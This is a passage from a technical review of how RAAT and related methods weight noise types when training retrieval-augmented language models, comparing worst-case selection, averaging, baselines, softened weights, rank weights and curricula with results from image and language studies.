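On MNIST, both studies found the same trade-off that RAAT showed when trained without its penalty. Compared with the avg strategy, the max strategy lost 5 points in one study and 14 in the other on ℓ∞ attacks, which the avg strategy had handled best. It gained 9 and 13 points, respectively, on ℓ1 attacks, which the avg strategy had handled worst. It also did better against an attacker who could choose the type of attack.

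On CIFAR10, the max strategy doesn't always trade accuracy on one type for accuracy on another, and when it does, the overall result can be worse. In Tramèr and Boneh's test, it was ahead on both types, though by less than 2 points on 1,000 images, which is close to sampling error. When they replaced ℓ1 attacks with small rotations and shifts, the two strategies finished within a point of each other on both datasets. In Maini and colleagues' test, the max strategy lost nearly 15 points on ℓ1 attacks, gained only 2.4 on ℓ∞ attacks, and had a lower score against an attacker free to use any type, which is the score it is meant to improve.

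Maini and colleagues attribute such failures to how the max strategy searches for the worst alteration. It builds a separate altered image for each attack type and then picks the worst one, so it can miss worse alterations that are reachable only by switching between types. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single alteration and picks the most damaging type at each small step. On CIFAR10 it scored 48.0% on ℓ∞ attacks, 64.3% on ℓ2, 53.0% on ℓ1 and 47.0% when the attack could be any of the three. It stayed within about a point of the avg strategy on ℓ2 and ℓ1 and beat it by 5.5 points on ℓ∞. Since this method also minimizes the worst-case loss, most of the neglect under the max strategy came from a poor search for the worst case.

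This makes the result less worrying for RAAT, which has only four candidate inputs for each question and can find the costliest exactly. But the max strategy was also hard to train. In Maini and colleagues' search over training settings on MNIST, it exceeded 40% accuracy against any type in only 10% of configurations, and the avg strategy was even more sensitive to the settings. A single published run could therefore misrepresent either strategy, and the same is true of the single runs behind RAAT.

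A misleading training loss can also prevent correction, as it did in the MNIST models. Tramèr and Boneh's max model classified 75.7% of images correctly under an ℓ2 attack that follows the model's gradient, the kind it had trained against, but only 59.7% under an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use gradients. The model had learned to make its gradients uninformative, so ℓ2 attacks looked weaker during training than they were, and the max strategy was less likely to select them. RAAT doesn't use gradients to build its noise, but it could have a similar problem with counterfactual noise. If the model learns to spot signs that a passage was edited, its loss with counterfactual noise falls and RAAT moves on to other types, even though a well-written false web page might still fool the model.

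Even an accurate training loss measures performance only on the training examples. On CIFAR10, Tramèr and Boneh's models reached 100% accuracy in training but only about 60% against any type of attack at test time. By the end of training, selecting the costliest type could therefore correct little, however uneven the test scores were.

In other image studies, too, neither strategy is reliably better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, trained small MNIST models against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks with a softened version of the max strategy. On one model it beat averaging on both types, by 0.9 points on ℓ∞ attacks and 0.15 points on ℓ2 attacks. But they found that neither strategy always gives the best results, especially when one attack is much stronger than the other. They argue that putting all the weight on one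 type at each step makes training unstable and generalizes less well to the other types, so they softened the maximum.

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reports this instability. Under the max strategy, test accuracy against attacks rose and fell from one epoch to the next, and none of the four existing methods compared was best on all three types of attack. One cause, which also applies to RAAT, is that the gradient of a maximum jumps whenever a different type becomes the costliest. If the two types call for different changes to the parameters, the model's scores on each may depend on which one it trained on last. Testing several checkpoints would show whether the fall with irrelevant noise lasted or was part of such a fluctuation.

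### When one type dominates

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the clearest case of neglect. Sun, Li and Lin trained image classifiers against three types of attack: small pixel changes (ℓ∞), local warping, and transformations of the whole image such as rotation. When they made the pixel attack stronger during max training, the model performed more and more like one trained against pixel attacks alone, on all three types. The pixel attack had the highest loss on so many images that the other attacks no longer affected the training.

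The effect was already visible at moderate strength. The table shows their results on CIFAR10. Each score is the average accuracy over several strengths of that attack.

| Training | Pixel changes | Local warping | Rotation and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | 0.82 | 9.34 | 57.28 |
| Pixel attacks only | 70.24 | 72.29 | 18.94 |
| Max over three types | 52.04 | 85.31 | 40.06 |
| Average over three types | 49.68 | 79.88 | 64.98 |
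| Average, with a stronger pixel attack | 64.11 | 82.45 | 51.36 |

The max strategy scored slightly higher than averaging on pixel changes and warping but 25 points lower on rotation. Although rotation was one of its three training types, it scored 17 points lower on rotation than the model trained on no attacks. Averaging also scored lower on rotation than that model when training used a stronger pixel attack, because a type with large losses can have a large influence on the average too. The neglected type also varies with the data. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs, the max strategy scored 11 points higher than averaging on rotation but 12 points lower on pixel changes and 21 points lower on warping.

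Training against pixel attacks alone cut the rotation score from 57 to 19, so the two types conflict. Sun, Li and Lin argue that this happens because models that resist pixel changes rely on the outlines of objects, while models that resist rotation spread their attention over more of the image. Warping doesn't conflict with pixel changes in this way, and a model trained only on pixel attacks resists it well. The types of retrieval noise probably conflict less too, as with pixel changes and warping, so training mainly on one type should harm resistance to the others less than pixel training harmed resistance to rotation.

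How much one type dominates depends on the model. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 7B's F1 scores with the three types of noise were within five points of each other. RAAT could therefore be expected to select at least two of the types during training, which made the published experiment a favourable test. In the multiple-choice test by Wu and colleagues, counterfactual noise nearly halved Llama-3 8B's accuracy, while the other two types barely changed it. On a model like that, RAAT would probably begin by selecting counterfactual noise for most questions, and training would be close to fine-tuning on counterfactual noise alone.

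That isn't necessarily harmful, since such a model already handles the other two types well. But it may learn a shortcut, such as trusting whichever passage comes first. The shortcut would raise its scores on all three types in RAG-Bench and lower them on ordinary search results, where the answer may be in the third passage.

How long the imbalance lasted would depend on whether the model could learn to recognize the false passages. If it could, the loss with counterfactual noise would fall toward the losses with the other types, and RAAT would spread its updates more widely. Otherwise, counterfactual noise could have the highest loss through both epochs, and the other types would get almost no updates.

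## When the highest loss is the wrong guide

Worst-case selection treats a high loss as a sign that the model needs more training on that type of noise. That is right if the model could learn to handle the type and hasn't done so yet. It is wrong if the input lacks the information that would settle the answer, because then more training won't lower the loss on new questions. The average loss on context version k is the sum of a part that training can't remove and a part that it can:

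$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_k(\theta) = H_k + D_k(\theta)$$

H_k is the lowest average loss that any model could reach from that input, and D_k is the current model's loss above that. RAAT and group DRO both compare the sums H_k + D_k. Suppose one type has H = 0.5 and D = 0.1, and another has H = 0.05 and D = 0.45. The rule picks the first type because its total is higher (0.6 against 0.5), although the model could reduce its loss more than four times as much on the second. A large model can push its training loss below H_k by memorizing the training answers, but this doesn't help it with new questions.

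### A group with wrong labels

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, ran a small experiment in which one group had a high loss that training couldn't remove. Each input was a pair of random numbers, and its label depended on whether their sum was positive. Two groups had 450 examples each and a third had 100. In one of the large groups, they flipped the labels of a randomly chosen 20% of the training examples. They trained a linear classifier for 400 epochs.

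Even a model that had learned the true rule perfectly couldn't predict which labels were wrong. Its lowest possible average loss on the noisy group is 0.50 (−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2), which it reaches by giving the rule's answer a probability of 0.8. The loss on the clean groups can fall well below that. The noisy group therefore had the highest loss throughout, and group DRO trained only on that group.

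The test data had no flipped labels. Over six runs, the worst-group test loss averaged 0.35 for group DRO and 0.25 for the rule that Piratla and colleagues propose instead. Group DRO's classifiers also varied more from run to run, with a variance of 1.88 against 0.32. All three groups followed the same true rule, so training on the noisy one alone still gave a usable classifier. But group DRO ignored 550 clean examples, and a fifth of the labels it did use made the model less confident in correct answers.

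The same thing happened with a deeper network on handwritten digits, where worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for the new rule. But flipped labels are an extreme case. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which group DRO had done well, the two methods were within a point of each other (76.6% and 76.1%).

### Choosing by gradient instead of by loss

The rule of Piratla and colleagues is to train on the group whose gradient most reduces the loss of all groups together. Let g_j be the gradient of group j's average loss ℓ_j. A step on group j with learning rate η changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_j. For a small step, the total loss afterwards is approximately

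$$\sum_i \ell_i(\theta - \eta g_j) \;\approx\; \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) \;-\; \eta\, g_j\cdot\sum_i g_i$$

The first sum on the right is the same whichever group the model trains on. The best group is therefore the one whose gradient has the largest dot product with the sum of all the gradients. A group scores well if its gradient is long and points the same way as the others.

Piratla and colleagues found this choice too jumpy to use directly. They keep a running weight for each group, as group DRO's online algorithm does, and raise it exponentially with the group's score. Gradient lengths also vary widely, so they replace the length of each gradient with the square root of the group's loss. The score of group j becomes

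$$s_j = \sum_i \sqrt{\ell_i\,\ell_j}\;\cos(g_i, g_j) = \ell_j + \sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\ell_i\,\ell_j}\;\cos(g_i, g_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. If all the groups' gradients are unrelated, only ℓ_j remains, and the update is the same as group DRO's. The rule thus adds to each group's loss a term that is positive when training on that group helps the other groups and negative when it harms them.

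To apply this to retrieval noise, we can treat the four context versions as the groups and use the average losses from the earlier two-question example. We use invented cosines between the gradients, with 0.8 between any two of the golden, irrelevant and relevant versions. The table gives the scores if the counterfactual version's gradient is unrelated to the other three, and if it also has a cosine of 0.8 with them.

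| Context version | Average loss | Score, counterfactual gradient unrelated | Score, counterfactual gradient aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| With relevant noise | 0.75 | 1.32 | 1.94 |
| With counterfactual noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Group DRO favours counterfactual noise in both cases because that type has the highest average loss. The gradient rule favours it only if training on counterfactual noise also helps with the other types.

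The rule needs gradients from a batch of questions, whereas RAAT updates on one question at a time. If the model has no way to determine whether the viaduct crosses the Oswin or the Lenn, the gradient on that question still points firmly toward "Oswin", the reference answer. Only averaging over many such questions would show that their gradients share no direction that carries over to new ones. The rule also needs a backward pass on every version, so it takes as much compute as uniform noisy training.

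Piratla and colleagues prove that their algorithm steadily reduces the average of the group losses, which for the four context versions is the objective of uniform noisy training. Their proof gives no guarantee for the worst type. The algorithm performed well on the worst groups in their tests, but the main reason for using RAAT was to limit the highest loss.

### Two passages that disagree

Counterfactual noise is the type most likely to have a loss that training can't remove, because the prompt contains two passages that name different rivers. Fang and colleagues note in their README that the altered passage needn't be a near-copy of the one beside it, but other differences between the passages don't establish which river is right.

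As calculated earlier, a model that can only guess between the two rivers has an average loss of about 0.35 per token. Memory lowers this limit. If the model knows the answer to 20% of the questions, roughly the share estimated for LLaMA-2 7B, and guesses on the rest, the limit is 0.8 × 0.35, or about 0.28.

In practice, training could remove most of the loss. When Fang and colleagues trained without the spread penalty, the model's F1 was 87.02 with counterfactual noise and 86.87 with the golden passage alone. So RAAT was not training the model on an impossible task. The model could have picked the right passage using memorized facts or cues such as traces the substitution left in the text.

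### Memory or traces of the substitution

*Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on the two routes. The researchers trained FiD, a question-answering model that reads each retrieved passage separately, and added a one-layer detector that labels each passage as altered or not. They made the altered passages by replacing the answer with a random name of the same kind, such as one person's name with another's. They also prompted GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, to find the altered passages.

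The table shows the results when 25% of the passages were altered. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were altered, and recall is the share of altered passages that the detector flagged. In a harder version of the test, called MacNoise, GPT-4 rewrote the passages instead of swapping names.

| Detector | Altered passages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, fine-tuned | Swapped names | 95.8 | 64.8 |
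| GPT-3.5, prompted | Swapped names | 32.3 | 51.0 |
| FiD, fine-tuned | Rewritten by GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Rewritten by GPT-4 | 26.1 | 49.9 |

Without any passages, FiD answered only 12–15% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 32–37%. Yet FiD was much better at detecting altered passages. GPT-3.5's precision was not far above the 25% that flagging passages at random would give. The comparison isn't quite fair because FiD was trained, but FiD knew too few answers to have caught nearly two-thirds of the altered passages mainly by remembering the truth, so it must have relied on something in the text.

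Some of the traces are easy to find. Hong and colleagues checked a sample by hand, and in 27.5% of the passages with swapped names, the new name clashed with its surroundings. One passage credited Victoria's Secret to Patrick Denham and then named his wife as Gaye Raymond, who has the real founder's surname. The researchers warn that a model trained on such passages may learn shortcuts, so they made MacNoise. None of the GPT-4 passages in the sample had such a clash, yet recall barely fell, so FiD was also using subtler signs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written text may have its own artifacts.

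They nevertheless argue that their detector doesn't depend on shortcuts or memorization, because FiD trained on Natural Questions also resisted altered passages on TriviaQA. That result rules out memorized answers to the training questions but not traces, because they altered the TriviaQA passages by the same name-swapping procedure. They also conclude that a detector needs training on both swapped and rewritten passages to handle both. This suggests that the detector relies on traces, since one wouldn't expect it to need both if it had learned to recognize falsehood in general.

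RAAT's counterfactual passages are closer to the swapped kind, because they differ from the originals only in the answer. The Divide-Then-Align results are also evidence against RAAT working mainly through the model's memory, since RAAT training made the model worse at questions that only its memory could answer.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues showing that fine-tuning makes a model rely more on memory when it already knows many of the training answers. In RAAT the reference answer is always the true one, so a model that knows it can ignore both passages and still get a low loss. Current models know far more answers than LLaMA-2 7B did, so selecting counterfactual noise might mainly teach them to answer from memory.

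### Training the opposite response

Some researchers want the model to do the reverse and follow the altered passage. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem that a model's memory goes out of date. If a company's files record a new fact, the model should use it instead of the old one in its memory. The paper's method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), trains the model to prioritize a passage that answers the question, then its own memory, then an irrelevant passage.

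KAFT teaches this through its choice of reference answer. When the passage is irrelevant, the reference is the answer the model gave without a passage before fine-tuning. When the passage contains a swapped answer, the reference is the swapped answer. Given a passage that says the viaduct crosses the Lenn, KAFT would therefore train the model to answer "River Lenn", whereas RAAT trains it to answer "River Oswin". KAFT's prompt contains only the altered passage and RAAT's also contains the true one, so the two methods don't flatly contradict each other. But a model trained both ways would have to learn to believe a passage that appears alone and to reject one of two that conflict.

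Li and colleagues also measured the effect of training a model on examples that require it to ignore its passage. They call this context noise, and it includes examples where the reference answer doesn't follow from the passage or the passage implies a different answer. They took questions that all of their pretrained models could answer from memory, swapped the answer in the passage, and counted how often the fine-tuned model gave the swapped answer. None of the four training sets below contained swapped answers, and the rows are ordered from most to least context noise.

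| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as the reference, whatever the passage | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, with a passage counted as relevant if it contains the answer's text | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, with stricter checks of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, without the noisy TriviaQA passages | 52% | 69% |

The less often a model had to disregard its passage during training, the more often it followed a passage that contradicted its memory. RAAT's counterfactual version requires the model to disregard a passage that implies an answer, so selecting this version repeatedly could also make the model less likely to follow passages that contradict its memory. The golden passage in the same prompt supports the reference answer, which should weaken the effect. Nobody seems to have measured the effect by testing a RAAT-trained model on a single passage with an updated fact.

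Researchers are still working both on keeping models faithful to retrieved passages and on helping them resist misleading ones. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a dataset of swapped answers for training models to stay faithful to the passage. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to fall back on memory when passages mislead it. The method compares responses with and without retrieval, and it beat earlier methods by a reported 22.89% in counterfactual tests without losing accuracy when the passages were correct. TRACE, the fine-tuning method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), likewise trains a model to use reliable passages and otherwise rely on what it knows. The loss with counterfactual noise measures how far a model is from the behaviour shown in the reference answers, so a high loss is worth reducing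 only if that behaviour is wanted.

### Subtracting a baseline

When losses include a part that training can't remove, one can estimate that part and subtract it before comparing them. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* for language models trained on a mixture of topics. They wanted a model that would do well on whichever topics it was later used for, so they trained on the topics with the highest losses. But some topics are harder to predict than others for any model, so with raw losses, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult text such as long news stories, even where the model had little left to learn.

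Their baselined loss compares the model with the best possible model for the topic. For a sentence x on topic z it is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

where p(x | z) is the true probability of the sentence within its topic and p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over a topic, this difference is never negative, and it equals the removable part D from the start of this section.

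Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Oren and colleagues estimated each topic's baseline with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model is a poor language model, but if its estimates are wrong by the same amount for every topic, the error doesn't change which topic comes out highest.

They tested the method on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news. Ordinary training on the mixture gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better) of 43 on reviews, versus 32 after training on reviews alone. Their method lowered the 43 by 5.5 points. Without the baseline, the model was less robust as the share of reviews shrank, because training again focused almost entirely on the news.

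Agarwal and Zhang (2022) generalize the idea in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They define a model's regret on a test distribution as its average loss minus the lowest average loss that any model in the permitted set achieves there. Minimax regret optimization minimizes the highest regret, rather than the highest loss as group DRO does.

Their example has two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model is a single guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

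| Guess | Loss, always 0.1 | Loss, 0 or 1 | Highest loss | Regret, always 0.1 | Regret, 0 or 1 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the highest loss selects 0.6 because it does slightly better on the coin flip. The coin flip determines this choice even though most of its loss is unavoidable, since even the best guess, 0.5, would lose 0.25. Minimizing the highest regret selects 0.3, which is almost as good on the coin flip and much better on the constant.

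### Baselines for question 1

The same subtraction can change which type of noise RAAT selects. In the earlier example, question 1's loss with relevant noise fell from 1.0 in the first epoch to 0.3 in the second, while the other losses stayed the same. Suppose the baseline is 0.35 with counterfactual noise, which is the loss from guessing between the rivers, and 0.05 for the other three versions.

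| Context version | Baseline | Loss, first epoch | Loss minus baseline, first epoch | Loss, second epoch | Loss minus baseline, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| With relevant noise | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| With counterfactual noise | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

In the first epoch, RAAT selects relevant noise with or without the baselines. In the second, it switches to counterfactual noise if it uses the raw losses, even though the model already does almost as well there as guessing allows. With the adjusted losses, it stays on relevant noise, where the model can still improve.

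Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient of the selected version, so the adjustment affects only which version is selected. The spread penalty would also need to use the adjusted losses, because otherwise it would push the golden loss up toward a counterfactual loss that can't come down.

Good baselines are harder to get for retrieval noise than for topics. A bigram model can't use the passages, so one would have to fine-tune a separate model on each context version and measure its loss on held-out questions. This would take four extra training runs, or less compute with a smaller model. One baseline per type is also crude for a method that compares losses question by question, because the limit varies between questions. The limit of 0.35 assumes a two-token answer with one token in doubt. It would be 0.69 for a one-token answer, 0.17 for a four-token answer with one token in doubt,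 and close to zero for a question whose answer the model remembers.

A baseline can also be too demanding. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example with three models and two distributions. Model A has losses of 0 and 1, model B has 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. C is the sensible choice, and minimizing the highest loss selects it. But A sets the baseline on the first distribution at 0, so C's highest regret is slightly over 0.5 and B's is exactly 0.5. Minimizing the highest regret therefore selects B. A model fine-tuned on only one type of noise could distort the comparison in the same way if it achieved its low loss by learning a behavior that fails on the other types.

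If the substitution leaves traces in RAG-Bench's counterfactual passages, a model fine-tuned on them would learn to spot the altered passages and reach a loss about as low as with the golden passage alone. The baseline for counterfactual noise would then be near zero, and subtracting it would seldom change what RAAT selects. Measuring that model's loss on false passages that people wrote from scratch would give a more realistic baseline.

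## Weightings between the average and the maximum

Subtracting a baseline can change which type of noise RAAT selects, but the selected type still gets all the weight. Uniform noisy training gives each of the four context versions a quarter of the weight. A method can also weight the versions unequally, or change the mix over time, so that the noise type with the highest loss gets the most training while the other versions still get some.

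### Softened weights

Yi, Hou and colleagues derived one such weighting in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021). They worked on data augmentation, where each training example has several altered copies. An adversary spreads weight over the copies so as to make the loss as high as possible, but pays a charge for moving away from equal weights. For the four context versions of one question, the adversary solves

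$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{k} q_k\,\mathcal{L}'_k \;-\; \tau\sum_{k} q_k\log(4q_k)$$

where the weights q can't be negative and add up to 1. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from equal ones. It is zero when every weight is 1/4, and it reaches its maximum of log 4, or about 1.39, when one version has all the weight. It also equals log 4 minus the entropy of the weights, so the charge amounts to a reward for spreading weight evenly. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets the size of the charge.

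At the best choice of weights, moving a little weight from one version to another gains the adversary nothing. The derivative with respect to each weight must therefore be the same number c for all four versions:

$$\mathcal{L}'_k - \tau\big(\log(4q_k) + 1\big) = c$$

Solving for the weight gives log q_k = ℒ′_k/τ plus a constant that doesn't depend on k. The weights are therefore proportional to exp(ℒ′_k/τ), and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives

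$$q_k = \frac{\exp(\mathcal{L}'_k/\tau)}{\sum_{h}\exp(\mathcal{L}'_h/\tau)}$$

The online group DRO algorithm also uses exponential weights, but it keeps one weight per group and accumulates it over many steps. Here each question gets its own weights, computed from its current losses.

Putting these weights back into the adversary's problem gives the value that training minimizes:

$$\tau\,\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\exp(\mathcal{L}'_k/\tau)\Big)$$

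This value always lies between the mean and the maximum of the four losses. In question 1 of the earlier example, the losses are 0.1 with the golden passage alone, 0.2 with irrelevant noise, 1.0 with relevant noise and 0.4 with counterfactual noise. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 1.22, 1.49, 7.39 and 2.23, which add up to 12.33. Dividing each by that sum gives the weights in the third row below.

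| Temperature τ | Golden alone | Irrelevant noise | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise | Value minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (worst-case selection) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.862 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.491 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.437 |
| Very large (plain average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.425 |

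The ratio between the weights of relevant and counterfactual noise is exp(0.6/τ). It is about 3.3 at τ = 0.5 and about 400 at τ = 0.1, so a small τ gives nearly all the weight to the costliest version. When τ is large, every exponent is close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal.

For large τ, the value is approximately the mean of the four losses plus 1/(2τ) times their variance. Softened weights therefore penalize spread among the losses, as RAAT's added term does. But they are never negative, so training never pushes the model to do worse on the golden passage.

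That holds only if the software treats the weights as constants during the backward pass. The gradient of the value above is exactly the weighted sum of the four gradients. If a program multiplies the losses by their weights and also differentiates the weights, then at τ = 0.5 the golden version of question 1 gets a weight of about −0.02 and relevant noise gets 0.95, which undoes most of the softening.

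### How softened weights change during training

If training cuts all four of question 1's losses to a tenth of their size and τ stays at 0.5, the weights become those in the τ = 5 row, because they depend only on the ratio of loss to temperature. With a fixed τ, the method therefore approaches uniform noisy training as the model learns. Worst-case selection would still give all the weight to relevant noise, even though its loss would be only 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the golden passage alone.

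Softening also limits the damage from a loss that can't fall. If the loss with counterfactual noise is stuck at 0.35 because the model can only guess between two rivers, and the other three losses are 0.05, selection trains only on counterfactual noise. At τ = 0.5, counterfactual noise gets a weight of 0.38 and each of the others gets 0.21. Counterfactual noise still gets too much weight, but the model also trains on the other three types.

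Softened weights also change gradually. In the second epoch of the earlier example, the loss with relevant noise has fallen to 0.3, so RAAT switches entirely to counterfactual noise, where the loss is 0.4. Softened weights at τ = 0.5 would be 0.27 for relevant noise and 0.33 for counterfactual noise. The gradual change avoids the jumps in the gradient that made the max strategy unstable in image classifiers.

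The softened weights are all positive, so every version needs a backward pass. This brings the computation per question back to 12 units, the same as uniform noisy training. A variant could run all four forward passes, draw one version at random with the softened weights as probabilities, and train only on that one. This would take 6 units per question and give the same average gradient, although individual updates would be noisier.

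### Results on language tasks

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of tests such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. They made five altered copies of each sentence by hiding 40% of its tokens and filling the gaps with another BERT model, and they set τ to 1. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks. Each row is the mean of five runs, except the third, which is from a single run.

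| Training | Development set | Test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 83.5 | 79.6 | 21.5 hours |
| Altered copies, equal weights | 84.1 | 79.7 | 31.6 hours |
| Altered copies, longer training | 84.3 | 80.1 | 107.5 hours |
| Altered copies, softened weights | 84.5 | 80.5 | 31.8 hours |

Softened weights beat equal weights by 0.4 points on the development set and 0.8 on the test set, and took almost the same time. On the test set, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points for equal weights and about 0.2 for softened weights, so the small gain is probably real. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, softened weights beat equal weights by 0.8 to 1.1 points on four image models.

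These scores measure accuracy on ordinary test examples. The experiments don't show whether the model got better at its hardest kind of altered sentence, and they don't include a comparison with training on only the copy with the highest loss. They do support the narrower claim that weighting copies by their loss can beat equal weighting with the same copies and the same computation.

Changing one word in a sentence can change its correct label. "She is my daughter" is an acceptable sentence, but "He is my daughter" is not, so Yi and colleagues had a separately trained model relabel the altered copies. When they kept the original labels instead, the average fell from 84.5 to 78.1, well below the result of training with no altered copies. A mislabelled copy tends to have a high loss, so weighting by loss gives it more weight. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the weighting, because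 they did not try the original labels with equal weights.

### Weights by rank

Another way to spread the weight is to use only the order of the groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, rank groups by training accuracy after each epoch and give the worst ones extra weight. If r is a group's rank, starting at 0 for the worst, and C is a cutoff chosen in advance, the weight is

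$$w = \frac{\log_2(C+2)}{\log_2(r+2)} \quad\text{for } r \le C, \qquad w = 1 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

With four groups and C = 2, the weights are 2, 1.26, 1 and 1. In their experiments, each group contained one person's reviews, and the test reviews came from people not in the training data. They argue that the worst group in training need not be the worst in testing, and that concentrating on it makes poor use of the data from the other groups. They report that their method outperformed several existing methods for group robustness.

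Rank weights would limit the influence of any type of retrieval noise whose loss can't be reduced, because the type with the highest loss never gets more than twice the weight of the type with the lowest. The weights also wouldn't depend on how far apart the losses are. In question 1, relevant noise would get 38% of the weight whether its loss was 1.0 or 0.41.

### Training from easy contexts to hard ones

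A curriculum takes its order from a difficulty ranking fixed before training instead of from the model's losses. Wang and colleagues built one for retrieval in *CL-RAG*, later retitled *DACL-RAG*. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 6,000 questions with five passages in each prompt, in three stages:

- **Easy:** the golden passage, a short rewriting of it aimed at the question, and retrieved passages to make up five. At least two passages contain the answer.
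- **Common:** the top five retrieved passages as they come, which may lack the answer.
- **Hard:** the top five with one of them, picked at random, replaced by a passage from another question's results or rewritten to contain false facts.

They then tested the models on ordinary search results and on the same results with one passage made irrelevant or counterfactual. The table gives EM averaged over four question sets.

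| Training | Ordinary search results | One irrelevant passage | One counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.89 | 44.10 | 44.32 |
| RAAT | 41.04 | 39.17 | 39.27 |
| Golden passage added to the results | 50.94 | 49.36 | 48.25 |
| Top five retrieved passages | 55.66 | 53.48 | 53.63 |
| RetRobust | 55.90 | 53.85 | 54.16 |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | 58.08 | 56.17 | 56.21 |

The curriculum has the best score in every column. It leads RetRobust by 2.2 points on ordinary results, 2.3 with an irrelevant passage and 2.1 with a counterfactual one, so added noise hardly changes its lead. The added passage lowered every model's score by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The curriculum model lost 1.9 points with either kind of passage, slightly more than the untuned model. The curriculum therefore made the model better at answering from search results in general, but not more resistant to one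 extra bad passage. The test was also mild, because four of the five passages stayed as they were.

The case for selection is that updates on what the model already does well are mostly wasted, so training should use the hardest input from the first step. Wang and colleagues make almost the opposite case for a curriculum. They argue that a model first has to learn to extract an answer from passages that plainly contain it, and that it learns more from hard contexts after that. They report that accuracy rose after each of the curriculum's three stages and fell significantly when they dropped the ordering.

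The disagreement is smaller for RAAT's data than it looks. Every context version includes the golden passage, so the model practises extraction even when it trains on the version with the highest loss. Because the answer is never missing, most of RAAT's prompts would be closer to the curriculum's easy stage than to its hard one.

Wang and colleagues attribute RAAT's poor score to this feature, arguing that a model always trained with a golden passage isn't prepared for ordinary search results. That can't be the whole explanation, since their golden-passage baseline has the same feature and did far better.

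One weakness of a fixed order is that nobody checks it against the model. *CL-RAG* puts irrelevant passages in the hardest stage, although irrelevant noise did the least harm to all six models that Fang and colleagues tested. A curriculum could base its stages on measured losses instead, but it would need new measurements for each model. Researchers still use curricula for this problem. *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2026) combines one with reinforcement learning for questions that require several documents.

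### Group DRO with groups based on difficulty

Group DRO can use groups other than types of noise. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) forms its groups from the model's success rate. The paper uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

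For each problem, the researchers record whether at least one of eight attempts succeeded and average this over recent steps. They sort the problems by that average into bins of width 0.1, and move a problem to another bin as the model improves. Each bin's weight is the exponential of a running average of its mean loss. These weights soften the maximum in the same way as those of Yi and colleagues, but they apply to groups of problems instead of copies of one sentence.

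A second method keeps the weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts per problem across bins, with an average of four. The table shows the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer out of eight, for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Ordinary training | Weighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
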